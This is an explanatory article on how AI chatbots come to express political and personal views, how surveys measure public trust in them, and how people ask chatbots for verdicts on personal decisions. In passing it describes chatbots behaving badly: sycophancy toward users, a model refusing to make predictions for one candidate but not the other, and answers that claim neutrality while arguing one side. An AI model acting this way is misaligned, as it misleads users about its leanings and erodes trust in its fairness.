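# How people interpret and trust the opinions of AI chatbots

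## What does it mean for a chatbot to give an opinion?

A chatbot is a conversational program that runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. People use them to fix code and plan meals, but also ask them whether abortion is wrong, whom to vote for or whether to leave a marriage. No reference work can settle these last questions, because the answers depend partly on what a person values. Yet the chatbot answers them in the same window and the same fluent prose it uses to give the boiling point of water, and the reader has to work out what kind of source the answer comes from and how much weight it deserves.

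When a person gives an opinion, such as that the city should cap rents, they normally report something they believed before anyone asked and will still believe tomorrow. It is unclear whether anything comparable lies behind a chatbot's answer. Researchers who study users can mostly leave that question open, but they need a label for the text itself. A stated view is an answer in which a chatbot takes or favours a side on a question of value or policy, whether or not anything like a belief lies behind it. A default answer is what the chatbot produces when nobody has told it which stance to take.

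### How an answer comes about

In the first stage of building the model, called pre-training, developers feed it an enormous quantity of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The resulting model continues whatever text it receives, whether that is the opening of a socialist pamphlet or of a libertarian blog post. Asking this raw model what it thinks about rent reveals little, because its training text contains many views on rent, in unequal amounts.

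Further training narrows the range. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate replies to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. OpenAI ran a similar exercise with people in the US, Mexico, South Africa, India and elsewhere. Participants ranked several replies to prompts for which the ideal reply was a matter of judgement, and the replies reflected different ideas of how best to answer. OpenAI used these rankings to check its written rules, but rating replies for training works in much the same way. A rater who finds a blunt verdict on rent control presumptuous and ranks it low pushes the model slightly towards caution. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, point out that this training gives a model default positions, which is why it makes sense at all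 to ask what views a chatbot expresses.

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave and use the document to create training material. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes how this works for Claude: the model generates conversations in which the guidelines matter, replies that fit them and rankings of possible replies, which the company can use to train later versions. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, which is based on five core values, in October 2026. Such documents are good evidence of what a company intends but weaker evidence of what its chatbot will write about rent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully match the rules, because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong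 thing by accident and cannot cover every situation users raise.

Finally, a chatbot's opinions can depend on instructions from the business that built the product. A business that builds on someone else's model (Anthropic calls it an operator, OpenAI a developer) can place its own instructions before the user's first message, and users usually do not see them. A tenants' union could tell its chatbot to argue for rent caps, and a landlords' association could tell the same model to argue against them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) makes balance the default on political questions but lets operators change it within limits. OpenAI ranks its own instructions above developers' and developers' above users', and treats objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version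 with its predecessor and found this ranking essentially unchanged. OpenAI has also promised never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other products, but this promise does not cover products that other firms build on its models.

### Four replies to one question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should control rents. Part of the dispute is factual: what happens to construction, repairs and the number of flats on the market. Part of it is about values, such as how much the security of sitting tenants should count against the interests of owners and newcomers. Here are four replies a chatbot might give, with invented content:

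- A refusal. The chatbot writes that it does not take positions on political questions and suggests the city's housing reports.
- A balanced answer. Caps protect tenants from sudden increases and let people stay near their jobs and schools; they can also shrink the supply of rentals and discourage repairs. Which of these matters more depends on the reader's priorities.
- An openly stated view. On balance the city should not do it, because new building would help more people, although the hardship for current tenants is real.
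- An answer that favours one side without saying so. It promises an overview, spends four paragraphs on shortages and decaying buildings, and closes with a line noting that some tenant activists disagree.

The last two may push a reader in the same direction, but when the verdict is stated openly, the reader knows it is there and can argue with it or discount it.

A chatbot's disclaimer that it cannot hold opinions is a poor guide to the rest of its reply. Röttger and colleagues read 100 replies in which models had failed to pick an option on a political questionnaire. Of these, 95 contained such a disclaimer, but 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 gave arguments for one side only, and just 6 were refusals to answer. Because 95 and 22 add up to 117, at least 17 of the 100 replies must have combined a disclaimer with a one-sided argument.

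It is also unclear whether a chatbot gives an opinion when it reports someone else's. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a 2023 post on the blog AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor counted a reply as a refusal even if it passed on the view of a third party, such as scientists or economists. That rule is defensible, but it groups together replies that readers may interpret differently. A chatbot asked about rent control might say that "most economists expect caps to reduce supply", which is a claim about economists that a reader can check. If it says instead that "most economists think caps are a bad idea", the reply includes a value judgement, and many readers will take it as the chatbot's own answer.

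Refusals can be lopsided too. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of predictions about the 2024 US presidential election, reports that an older Claude model declined to give figures for Kamala Harris, saying it aimed "to avoid making partisan predictions", but did not decline for Donald Trump. Each reply might look fine by itself, and an ordinary user has little reason to compare the two and notice the difference.

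*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that taking some position is unavoidable on any political topic, and that even holding neutrality as an ideal means affirming particular values, such as tolerance and civility. This seems right in principle, because somebody has to choose which two sides a balanced answer presents and how to word them. But the four replies about rent may still lean to different degrees, and researchers can try to measure how far an answer leans.

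### Why a chatbot with "no opinions" still picks one

In 2023 ChatGPT was known for the disclaimer "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". OpenAI said that February that the workers who fine-tuned the chatbot trained it to refuse to express opinions on controversial political questions. Later that year newspapers reported a study in which ChatGPT supposedly sided with Democrats most of the time. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor put the study's 62 propositions to the chatbot directly, among them "The freer the market, the freer the people". GPT-4, the paid version, refused to give an opinion on 52 of them and answered outright on 5. GPT-3.5, the free version, refused on 33 and answered on 24. When Narayanan and Kapoor instead made the chatbot choose from a list of options, both versions gave a direct answer about 80% of the time.

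The way a model produces text is enough to explain why it might disclaim having opinions when asked an open political question, yet choose a side when told to answer only "agree" or "disagree". It need not be contradicting itself or revealing a secret opinion. A model builds a reply from a series of likely next words, and training has made the disclaimer the most likely opening to an open political question. But training has also taught the model to follow instructions, and a disclaimer would break the instruction to answer with one of two labels. The model therefore gives the likelier label, even if the difference is slight. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that OpenAI also trained its models to comply closely with requests for an exact layout, because another program often needs to read the output.

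Researchers disagree about how much a forced choice reveals. Röttger and colleagues think that when a model has to be pushed into picking a side, its choice reveals little about the model. They gave ten models the same 62 propositions from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and varied how hard they pushed for an answer. The strongest prompt said that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied. GPT-4 almost never did, which seems inconsistent with the 80% in the blog post, though the prompts were worded differently and the model version may have differed too. When the team asked for free text with a clear stance, such as a blog post, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in multiple-choice form. Mistral 7B, a small open model, did the same on 23, and neither model switched from disagreement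 to agreement on any proposition.

Those models are now old, but newer models' answers also depend on format. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire and found them all left of the parliamentary centre. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, and most agreed most closely with parties of the centre and centre-right. The questionnaire offered four answers and the referenda two, so the size of the shift deserves some caution. A ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to answer 98% of the time in the main version of the test, even though its instructions allowed only yes or no.

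When a chatbot is made to pick a side, as when a user types "just tell me, yes or no", some of its picks reflect a stable tendency and some are close to a coin flip, and a single answer does not show which. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, for example truthfulness or privacy, and let them reply "equal" or "depends". Depending on the model, they gave one of these replies between 48% and 100% of the time. A forced choice would have turned every such reply into a preference. But when the researchers kept only the comparisons in which a model had freely chosen a side, the resulting ranking of values matched its forced choices in concrete dilemmas much better. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match.

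### Trust, reliance and changed minds

Researchers who study chatbot users measure three things that headline writers often confuse. Reported trust is how much people say they trust a source when surveyed. Reliance is what they do with an answer, such as adopting it, acting on it or letting it decide for them. Opinion change is a difference in what they think about the issue itself. Researchers measure it by asking people their views before and after a conversation or, better, by randomly assigning people to have the conversation or not and comparing the groups.

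People can trust a chatbot, rely on it, and be persuaded by it in almost any combination. A tenant might tell a pollster that she does not trust chatbots, then ask one how to vote on a rent measure because the ballot is due, and vote that way. She relied on it entirely despite her reported distrust, and she may have no more of an opinion on rent control than before. A survey that finds widespread distrust therefore does not show that chatbots lack influence. A landlord might read a chatbot's balanced answer with no intention of following it, but find an argument he had not heard and soften his view. He changed his mind without trusting or relying on the chatbot, so an experiment in which a chatbot changes minds does not show that people would go to one for advice.

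In the classic account of why people believe one source over another, developed by Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale in the early 1950s, a source's credibility depends on its perceived expertise and its perceived good faith. A lobbyist for landlords may know more about the rental market than anyone else in the room and still persuade nobody, because listeners doubt that the lobbyist will be honest with them. Chatbots seem to know a great deal and have no financial interests of their own. But people may still question their good faith, because companies train them, operators may give them instructions, and they tend to agree with whoever is asking, which is known as sycophancy.

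Both parts of credibility are perceptions and can be wrong. Askell and Carlsmith argue that depending on an AI system for information can be healthy, as it is with a good encyclopedia, provided that people's trust responds to how reliable the source is. This is at least possible for the factual half of the rent question, since users can check some of the claims. The half about values has no agreed set of correct answers, so users can't judge the chatbot by its track record. They have to rely on cues such as tone, fluency and whether the answer matches what they already thought.

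### Reading the numbers

Experiments on opinion usually report their results in one of two ways. The first is a standardised effect, written d:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose people rate their support for rent control from 0 to 100, and the average is 55 among those who talked to a chatbot and 50 among those who did not. If the standard deviation is 25, then d is the 5-point difference divided by 25, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If we draw one person at random from each group and the chatbot had no effect, the person who talked to it would score higher half the time. Assuming bell-shaped scores, that rises to about 56% of the time with a d of 0.2 and about 71% with a d of 0.8, so the groups overlap a good deal even when the effect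 is large.

The other way is a change in percentage points. If support rises from 40% of people to 45%, it has risen by five percentage points, or by 12.5% of the starting figure, and press releases sometimes use the larger number. Studies often also use "points" for movement along a 0-to-100 scale, which is a different measure. An average shift of five points on that scale could mean that everyone moved by five, or that one person in ten moved by fifty and the rest did not move.

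The two measures can also give different impressions of the same result. A five-point difference on the scale is a d of 0.2 when the standard deviation is 25, as in the example, but a d of 0.5 when it is 10. "Small" describes the size of an effect relative to the differences between people, which has little to do with its consequences. If a referendum on rent control stands at 48%, a campaign that wins over a net three voters in every hundred changes the law.

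## How many people consult chatbots about politics, and how far do they trust them?

About half of American adults use chatbots, mostly for things other than politics. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. In the survey, 49% said they use chatbots, and about a quarter said they use one daily. Around four in ten use one to search for information, and 13% get news from one.

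Estimates of political use vary widely because pollsters count different things. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, analysed a survey of 2,954 Americans that the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis ran in October 2025. About two in ten had got political information from a chatbot at least once in the previous week. Only a third of these people, or about 7% of adults, ticked "finding information about politics" when asked what they had used chatbots for that week. The others may have run into politics while asking about something else. The 7% figure is a low estimate of deliberate use, because 44% of the same group ticked a separate option for checking current events.

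The polling company Verasight got a much higher figure from 1,000 US adults in March 2026. In its *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves 44% who do. Nearly a quarter had used them to fact-check something they saw or heard, and 8% to gather material to win an argument. The wording of the question probably pushed the figure up. Verasight didn't specify a time period, and it asked people why they use chatbots this way, so anyone who never did had to pick the one option that contradicted the question's premise.

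AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, falls in between. Of 1,036 US adults interviewed in July and August 2026, 22% got information about the government from a chatbot at least once a week. The share who never did fell from 69% to 51% in two years. Still, only 4% went to a chatbot first to check a piece of election news, while 37% started with an internet search. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports a Gallup poll from May in which 7% of Americans relied on AI tools for news "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

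All of these figures leave out people who read a language model's answer without opening a chatbot. Google and other search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results, and six in ten Americans in the Pew survey read them. Someone who looks up a candidate on Google and reads the summary may truthfully tell a pollster that they never ask chatbots about politics.

### Voters in Britain

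For *How AI is shaping elections*, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen (2026) surveyed 2,137 UK adults, of whom 20.3% named chatbots as a source of political information and 24.6% named Google's AI summaries. They suggest that political use of chatbots may have more than doubled since July 2024, when a UK AI Security Institute survey put it at 9%, though they note that the samples differ.

Yousefi and colleagues matched their sample to the population on age, gender and ethnicity, but 93.1% of the sample had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of the UK public in an Ipsos study for the BBC, also from 2026. If chatbot users in the general population ask about politics as often as those in the sample, the 20.3% falls to about 13%. That would still be an increase since 2024, but a much smaller one.

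In the same survey, 35.8% of respondents had used AI to fact-check political information, often something they had seen on social media. If that figure has the same base as the 20.3%, many people check political claims with AI but don't consider it a source of political information. Some of them may also have been thinking of search summaries.

Few people have asked a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. In the survey by Yousefi and colleagues, 4.5% had done so and 14.1% were open to it. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a poll of Scots taken in the week before the May 2026 Scottish Parliament election. In that poll, 71% had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election, but 7% had used one to help decide their vote (13% among 16-to-24-year-olds).

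Yousefi and colleagues argue that 14.1% of voters would be enough to matter in an election. That conclusion seems premature, because being open to a chatbot's help doesn't mean seeking it, and "help" might mean looking up which party wants to freeze bus fares. De León, Votta and colleagues (2025) asked over 1,000 Dutch citizens how likely they were to consult an AI tool about candidates, parties or election issues, and 77% said it was unlikely. In the Verasight poll, 63% of Americans were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to choose a candidate in the midterms. The other 37% were at least somewhat comfortable, several times the share of Britons who have tried it, so the practice could grow.

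### Do 12% of people trust chatbots, or 63%?

Surveys of trust seem to contradict each other even more. In the Weidenbaum survey, 12% of Americans trusted political information from chatbots "most of the time" or "just about always", and more than half "almost never" did. Two months later, Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 British adults how far they trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information. The share who trusted it at least somewhat was 63% for elections, 67% for health, 69% for legal matters, 70% for climate change and 71% for public services.

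Much of the gap comes from where the researchers drew the line. Enock and Margetts offered four answers, from "not at all" to "very much", and their 63% includes everyone who chose "somewhat". Only 15.6% trusted chatbots "very much" on elections, which is close to Shin's 12%. The AP-NORC poll is useful here because the same people answered several differently worded questions:

| Survey | Question | Firm trust | In between | Little or none |
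|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin, US | How much of the time do you trust political information from chatbots? | 12% | under 38% | over 50% |
| AP-NORC, US | How much do you trust chatbots' information about the government? | 7% | 22% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, US | How confident are you that information from AI is reliable and factual? | 9% | 41% | 49% |
| AP-NORC, US | How often are chatbots' results based on factual information? | 16% | 43% | 41% |
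| Enock and Margetts, UK | How far do you trust the accuracy of chatbots' information about elections? | 16% | 47% | 37% |

Firm trust is between 7% and 16% in every row, but the share of people who choose a middle answer ("somewhat", "a moderate amount" or "sometimes") varies more. From the AP-NORC poll alone, a headline writer could accurately report that 7% of Americans trust chatbots or that 59% think they are factual at least sometimes. However, somebody who thinks a source is factual "sometimes" may not trust it at all.

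The scale can't explain the whole gap between Americans and Britons, however. Even if we count every answer above "almost never" as trust, fewer than half of the Americans in the Weidenbaum survey trusted chatbots on politics, compared with 63% of the Britons.

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how the surveys recruited people. The Pew and AP-NORC surveys use probability panels, whose organisers pick households at random and invite them to join. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where volunteers sign up to take studies for money. Of their respondents, 92.7% had used a chatbot, and use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. Enock and Margetts say their volunteers are likely to be more comfortable online than the general public, and warn against treating their usage rates as national ones. The same caution should apply to their trust figures.

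We can estimate roughly how much this matters. Enock and Margetts report an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of people who trust chatbots divided by the number who don't. For elections, the odds among weekly users were 3.27 times the odds among everyone else. About 68% of the sample used chatbots weekly. For overall trust to come out at 63%, around 72% of weekly users and 44% of the others must have trusted chatbots at least somewhat. (So weekly users were about 1.6 times as likely to trust them. Enock and Margetts write that regular users were over three times "more likely" to do so, which confuses odds with probability.)

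The Ipsos study for the BBC found that 35% of the UK public use chatbots weekly. With that mix, trust on elections would be:

0.35 × 72% + 0.65 × 44% ≈ 54%

This estimate is crude because it ignores the other characteristics in the statistical model and assumes that people who have never used a chatbot trust it as much as occasional users do. Non-users probably trust it less, which would put the true figure below 54%. Even so, the adjustment lowers the UK result by nine points from 63%, bringing it close to the 50% of Americans who told AP-NORC they were at least somewhat confident in AI information.

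Nationality therefore explains little. Respondents to the Scottish survey live in the UK, but their views were much like the Americans'. Only 13% considered chatbots' political information completely or very accurate, and 40% agreed that it is biased.

Trust also depends on what people ask about, but it is hard to say how much. In the AP-NORC poll, 50% were at least somewhat confident in information from AI in general, while 29% had at least moderate trust in what chatbots say about the government. The first poll question also covered search results, and the two questions had different answer options, so the 21-point difference isn't all due to politics. Enock and Margetts kept the wording constant, and trust was only eight points lower for elections than for public services. However, "information about elections" includes the date of the vote and the location of polling stations, and people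 may trust a chatbot with those but still doubt its account of a party's record.

Ratings of accuracy also depend on who gives them. Yousefi and colleagues surveyed people who had used AI for political information. Most judged the answers they got mostly or completely accurate and politically neutral, and fewer than 2% found them completely inaccurate. These people had chosen to ask, presumably because they expected a decent answer, and many would have had no easy way to spot a bad one. The Scottish survey included everyone in its accuracy question, even the 71% who had never used AI for political information, so it is not surprising that its results were less favorable.

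Nearly all of these questions ask about "information", so they provide little evidence of whether people trust a chatbot's opinions. A tenant asked whether she trusts what chatbots tell her about rent control may think of vacancy rates, and not of the chatbot's view on whether rent control is a good policy. The few questions that come closer to asking about judgement suggest that people are warier of it. Yousefi and colleagues found that respondents were fairly trusting of most kinds of political information from AI, except help in deciding how to vote. In the study by Enock and Margetts, trust fell to 38% for personal relationships, where there is often no fact to look up.

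### Do people trust chatbots more than politicians?

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs online consultations called Global Dialogues, states in its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* that "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives".

This seems to misdescribe the organisation's own data. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that participants rated how far they trusted various people and institutions, and the analysts then compared the ratings. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, a newsletter article on the project's fourth round, reports that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The 58% is therefore the share who trust their chatbot, regardless of how much they trust elected officials.

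The two statements are quite different. If all of the 28% who trust politicians also trust their chatbot, only 30% of people trust the chatbot and not politicians. That figure reaches 58% only if nobody trusts both. Someone who distrusts both, but distrusts politicians more, would also count as trusting chatbots "more", so the real share could be higher or lower than 58%. The only way to find it is to compare each participant's two answers. The newsletter adds its own mistake by saying that "thirty percent more people" trust their chatbot. The gap is 30 percentage points, so just over twice as many people trust their chatbot as trust politicians.

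Even the corrected comparison needs care. Around 1,050 people in 68 countries, or about 15 per country, took part in that round, which consisted of structured online sessions about relationships between humans and AI. They seem to be unusually heavy users. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 43% of its participants use AI for emotional support weekly, while only 10% of Americans in the Pew survey use chatbots that way at all. Country and wording may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The trust figure also depends on which rounds are counted. *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, also from the Project, pools three rounds and puts trust in chatbots at 50%.

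Chatbots have no such lead in American polls based on random samples. When AP-NORC asked how much people trust 15 sources for information about the government, chatbots came last. Some 7% trusted them a great deal or quite a bit, compared with 12% for social media, 15% for the president and 27% for public broadcasters. Chatbots did better when the same respondents judged how often various things are based on facts. For chatbots' results, 16% said always or often, compared with 18% for media reporting, 12% for each party's campaign messages and 10% for policymakers' decisions.

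Hovland's distinction between expertise and good faith helps reconcile these results. The Global Dialogues question, about acting in a person's best interests, is mainly about good faith, and politicians do badly on that almost everywhere. The AP-NORC question about facts is closer to expertise. Its question about information on the government mixes the two, and may favour sources with access to the government, such as the president. Whether people trust chatbots more than politicians therefore depends on what they are trusting them to do.

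Survey results also differ on whether people trust chatbots more than the press. In the Weidenbaum survey, 37% of Americans trusted traditional media on politics most of the time or more, three times the figure for chatbots. In Britain, Enock and Margetts found that respondents trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television on every topic, though less than experts and online search. This is probably partly because their sample consisted of keen internet users. But Barron (2026), in *How are AI chatbots helping voters choose who to vote for*, reports another British poll in which 23% thought AI gives a more accurate picture of political issues than the BBC.

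### The tool and the company behind it

People say they trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, reports that 56.6% of respondents in its Global Dialogues data trusted AI chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them, while 34.6% trusted AI companies and 36.9% distrusted them. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the project asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests but whether companies "do what is right", and a company could serve its customers well while behaving badly towards everyone else.

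People can trust a product and think little of its manufacturer without contradicting themselves. A driver can rely on a car's brakes whatever the company's directors are like, because the brakes either work or don't. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot's opinions, because the company helps shape them and users can't test them the way they test brakes.

There is also some evidence that a company's reputation affects how far people trust its chatbot. Yousefi and colleagues asked people how far they would trust political information from particular products. Respondents rated ChatGPT the most trustworthy, while 32.8% rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, "extremely untrustworthy", and 18.3% said the same of Meta AI. Most respondents had probably never used Grok, so many must have judged it by its owner or by what they had read in the news. About six in ten Americans in the Pew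 survey lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

### Age, party and country

Younger Americans are more likely to get political information from chatbots and to trust it. In the Weidenbaum survey, 27% of people under 30 had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. 17% of the younger group and 6% of the older group trusted such information. Much of this difference may arise because younger people are more likely to use chatbots at all. In the Pew survey, 66% of the younger group used them, compared with 23% of the older group.

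The age pattern may even reverse among people who use chatbots about equally often. When Enock and Margetts held usage constant, the odds of trusting chatbots on elections rose 12% with each extra decade of age. Yousefi and colleagues found no significant age differences in political use, in a sample made up almost entirely of chatbot users. However, older people who take paid online surveys may not be typical of their age group.

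In Scotland, 48% of 16-to-24-year-olds agreed that AI's political information is biased, compared with 40% overall. Luxton and colleagues conclude that the heaviest users are the most sceptical, and suggest that people learn the technology's limits by using it. A comparison of age groups doesn't establish this, because even in the groups that used chatbots most, most people did not use them often for the election, and the sceptics may be the ones who avoided them. Enock and Margetts compared users with non-users directly and found that regular users were more trusting on every topic. Their survey can't show whether using chatbots makes people trust them or whether people who already trust chatbots use them more.

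In the United States, party makes almost no difference to whether people use or trust chatbots for political information. In the Weidenbaum survey, 22% of Republicans, 20% of independents and 19% of Democrats had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, and about one in ten of each group trusted it. Trust in traditional media differs far more by party, with more than half of Democrats but only about a quarter of Republicans trusting them on politics. Attitudes to AI companies have also begun to differ. In the Pew survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, a gap that did not exist two years earlier. If people come to see chatbots as belonging to one political side, trust in their answers could also divide by party.

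In Britain, people on the right are slightly more likely to get political information from chatbots and to trust it. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, were the most likely to use chatbots this way (23.9%) and trusted the information most, while Green supporters were the least likely (14%) and trusted it least. Usage rates among Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat supporters were within two points of each other. Enock and Margetts also found that trust in chatbots on elections was slightly higher among respondents further to the right.

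Good comparisons between countries are scarcer. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) used the same questions in several countries and found that 54% of people had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week, ranging from 70% in Argentina to 29% in France. The French figure was low more because Google had not yet launched its summaries there than because of French attitudes. Half of those who saw such answers trusted them, but many said they check other sources when the subject is health or politics.

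Americans' trust in AI chatbots and the information they give changed more between 2024 and 2026 than it differs by party. The share with little or no confidence that AI information is reliable and factual fell from 64% to 49%, according to AP-NORC. The share who highly trust chatbots for information about the government rose from 3% to 7%, and the share who think chatbots' results are always or often factual doubled from 8% to 16%. Over the same period, trust in the federal government's own information fell on every topic AP-NORC asked about in both years.

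## What judgements do people ask chatbots to make for them?

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies how people bring personal questions to chatbots, such as whether to quit a job or whether a friend is angry. It uses chat logs, which record what people typed rather than what they remember and are willing to admit in a survey. The paper separates oracle-style requests, in which the user wants the chatbot to make the judgement or decision, from requests for material that helps users make their own.

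Cheng and colleagues use the word "oracle" partly as a warning. People have long consulted Delphi, tarot cards and coin flips, and the researchers argue that the benefit came mostly from people's own reactions to the answers. Someone who flips a coin, gets "stay" and feels disappointed has learned that she wants to leave. A chatbot's answer is specific, confident and tailored to her, so it leaves her less to work out. The study was motivated by this worry but didn't measure whether it is justified.

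### Eight kinds of request

The typology covers four tasks, each with an oracle-style form and an alternative. Here it is applied to someone who has fallen out with a flatmate (the examples are invented):

| Task | Oracle-style request | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting people | Interpreter: "Why has she stopped talking to me?" | Contextualizer: "What are some reasons flatmates stop talking?" |
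| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Was it unfair to ask her for more rent?" | Deliberator: "What would make it fair or unfair to ask for more?" |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: "Should I move out?" | Strategist: "What are my options if we can't make up?" |
| Writing to others | Ghost-writer: "Write her an apology." | Editor: "Here's my apology. Make it shorter." |

Cheng and colleagues applied this scheme to two public collections of chats. They took about 60,000 English prompts with some personal or subjective element from WildChat, which holds conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. They also took 8,526 prompts and replies from ThoughtTrace, which came from 1,058 people in 2026. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign each prompt to one of the eight roles or to none. Only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts fitted a role.

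In both collections, more than 90% of requests about what someone meant or whether something was right were oracle-style. The figure was about 45% for requests about what to do and just over half for personal writing.

The 90% figure is less alarming than it looks because the scheme classifies questions by their wording. "Was it unfair of me?" counts as oracle-style even if the user only wants a second opinion. People normally ask friends the same way, and few would ask for a list of the considerations that bear on fairness.

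### Are oracle-style requests becoming more common?

Cheng and colleagues also built a tool that let people donate their chat histories. Fifty-two Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters donated 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The researchers received labels and dates for the messages but not their text.

The odds that a personal question from the same donor was oracle-style rose by 40% a year. Someone who phrased half of her personal questions that way one year would phrase about 58% of them that way the next. Requests to interpret people and to make decisions became more common, while requests for possible approaches became less common.

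However, oracle-style requests did not rise significantly as a share of everything the donors typed, partly because people asked for fewer ghost-written personal messages. The total number of messages doubled each year, and the number of oracle-style requests grew slightly faster. In WildChat, the oracle-style share didn't change significantly over 14 months, although requests to interpret people and to judge right and wrong made up a larger share of personal questions. The evidence for a general shift towards asking for verdicts is therefore mixed, but heavy users now ask for many more than they used to.

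The donors are also few, and unusual in being willing to upload years of private chats. Of 932 people who began the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. The earliest three months contain only 82 messages, from three people. The chatbots also changed over the period, so users may have adapted to better models.

The labelling is another weak point. Two people checked 219 of Gemini's labels and agreed with the model about as often as with each other, in a bit over 70% of cases. But of the 30 messages Gemini had labelled as requests to interpret people, one checker agreed on 9 and the other on 14. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model often chose this label because of a message's topic. If so, part of the apparent growth in such requests, the strongest trend in the donated data, may just be growth in messages about feelings and relationships.

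In ThoughtTrace, people aged 34 and under made more oracle-style requests than older people, men made more than women, and people who used AI at least weekly made more than those who used it less. Younger people also made more among the 52 donors, but that difference was not statistically significant.

### People underestimate how often they ask for verdicts

Before seeing any analysis, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions third, but it was the most common role in their histories. They ranked the deliberator role second, but it was second from last.

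Some of this mismatch may come from the questionnaire's wording. It described the deliberator role as helping the user "get more information to make a judgment". A donor could reasonably have counted looking up salaries before a job interview under this role, but the classifier would have treated it as a factual question and left it out. The underestimate of decision requests is harder to explain this way, because "decide what I should do" is fairly clear.

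After seeing their results, 35 donors expressed surprise, and 19 said they intended to make fewer oracle-style requests. One wrote that they tend to let AI make their decisions when under stress, and go back to working things out when life calms down. The tool labelled the two styles "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would want a high score on the first. Still, the donors didn't reject advice altogether. Asked how they would like an AI to respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help and 6 towards direction.

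### Why ask a chatbot and not a person?

The donors' most common reason for taking personal questions to AI was that it was available when they needed it (81%), and 58% said it felt less judgemental than a person.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people also ask an AI for different things than they ask a person. They had 520 Americans discuss a real decision, such as whether to ask for a raise, with a partner they believed to be either an AI or another participant. Both partners were language models, and one played a human. Oracle-style messages made up 20% of those sent to the apparent AI and 11% of those sent to the apparent human. However, the model playing a human also wrote differently, which may have led people to send it fewer such messages.

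People asked the AI for more verdicts but didn't trust it more. They rated both partners about equally trustworthy, and their leanings on the decision shifted by about the same amount with each. People who made at least one oracle-style request shifted more than those who made none, but this may be because people who are unsure are more likely both to ask and to shift.

Before they began, participants in the AI group wrote a metaphor for AI. Those whose metaphors were one standard deviation warmer had 55% higher odds of making an oracle-style request. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people turn to chatbots for judgements because they see them as both competent and kind. The researchers didn't vary how warm the AI seemed, so the experiment doesn't establish this.

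Better causal evidence about the effect of the chatbot's own behaviour comes from a three-week trial in which other researchers randomly assigned 1,015 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Cheng and colleagues analysed the 95,405 messages and found oracle-style rates of 5.4%, 5.5% and 4.4% respectively. The sycophantic and challenging chatbots therefore both drew slightly more requests for verdicts than the balanced one. They also gave more verdicts, so users may simply have asked for more of what they were getting.

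### Can chatbots give fewer verdicts?

Cheng and colleagues made models less likely to supply an interpretation or decision by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the user wants to figure the matter out for themselves. When they had to infer the user's goal, three commercial models (from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) inferred in 47% to 58% of cases that the user wanted a fast answer. Further training on pairs of replies, one with a verdict and one without, taught a model to favour the reply without a verdict and worked about as well as the added sentence.

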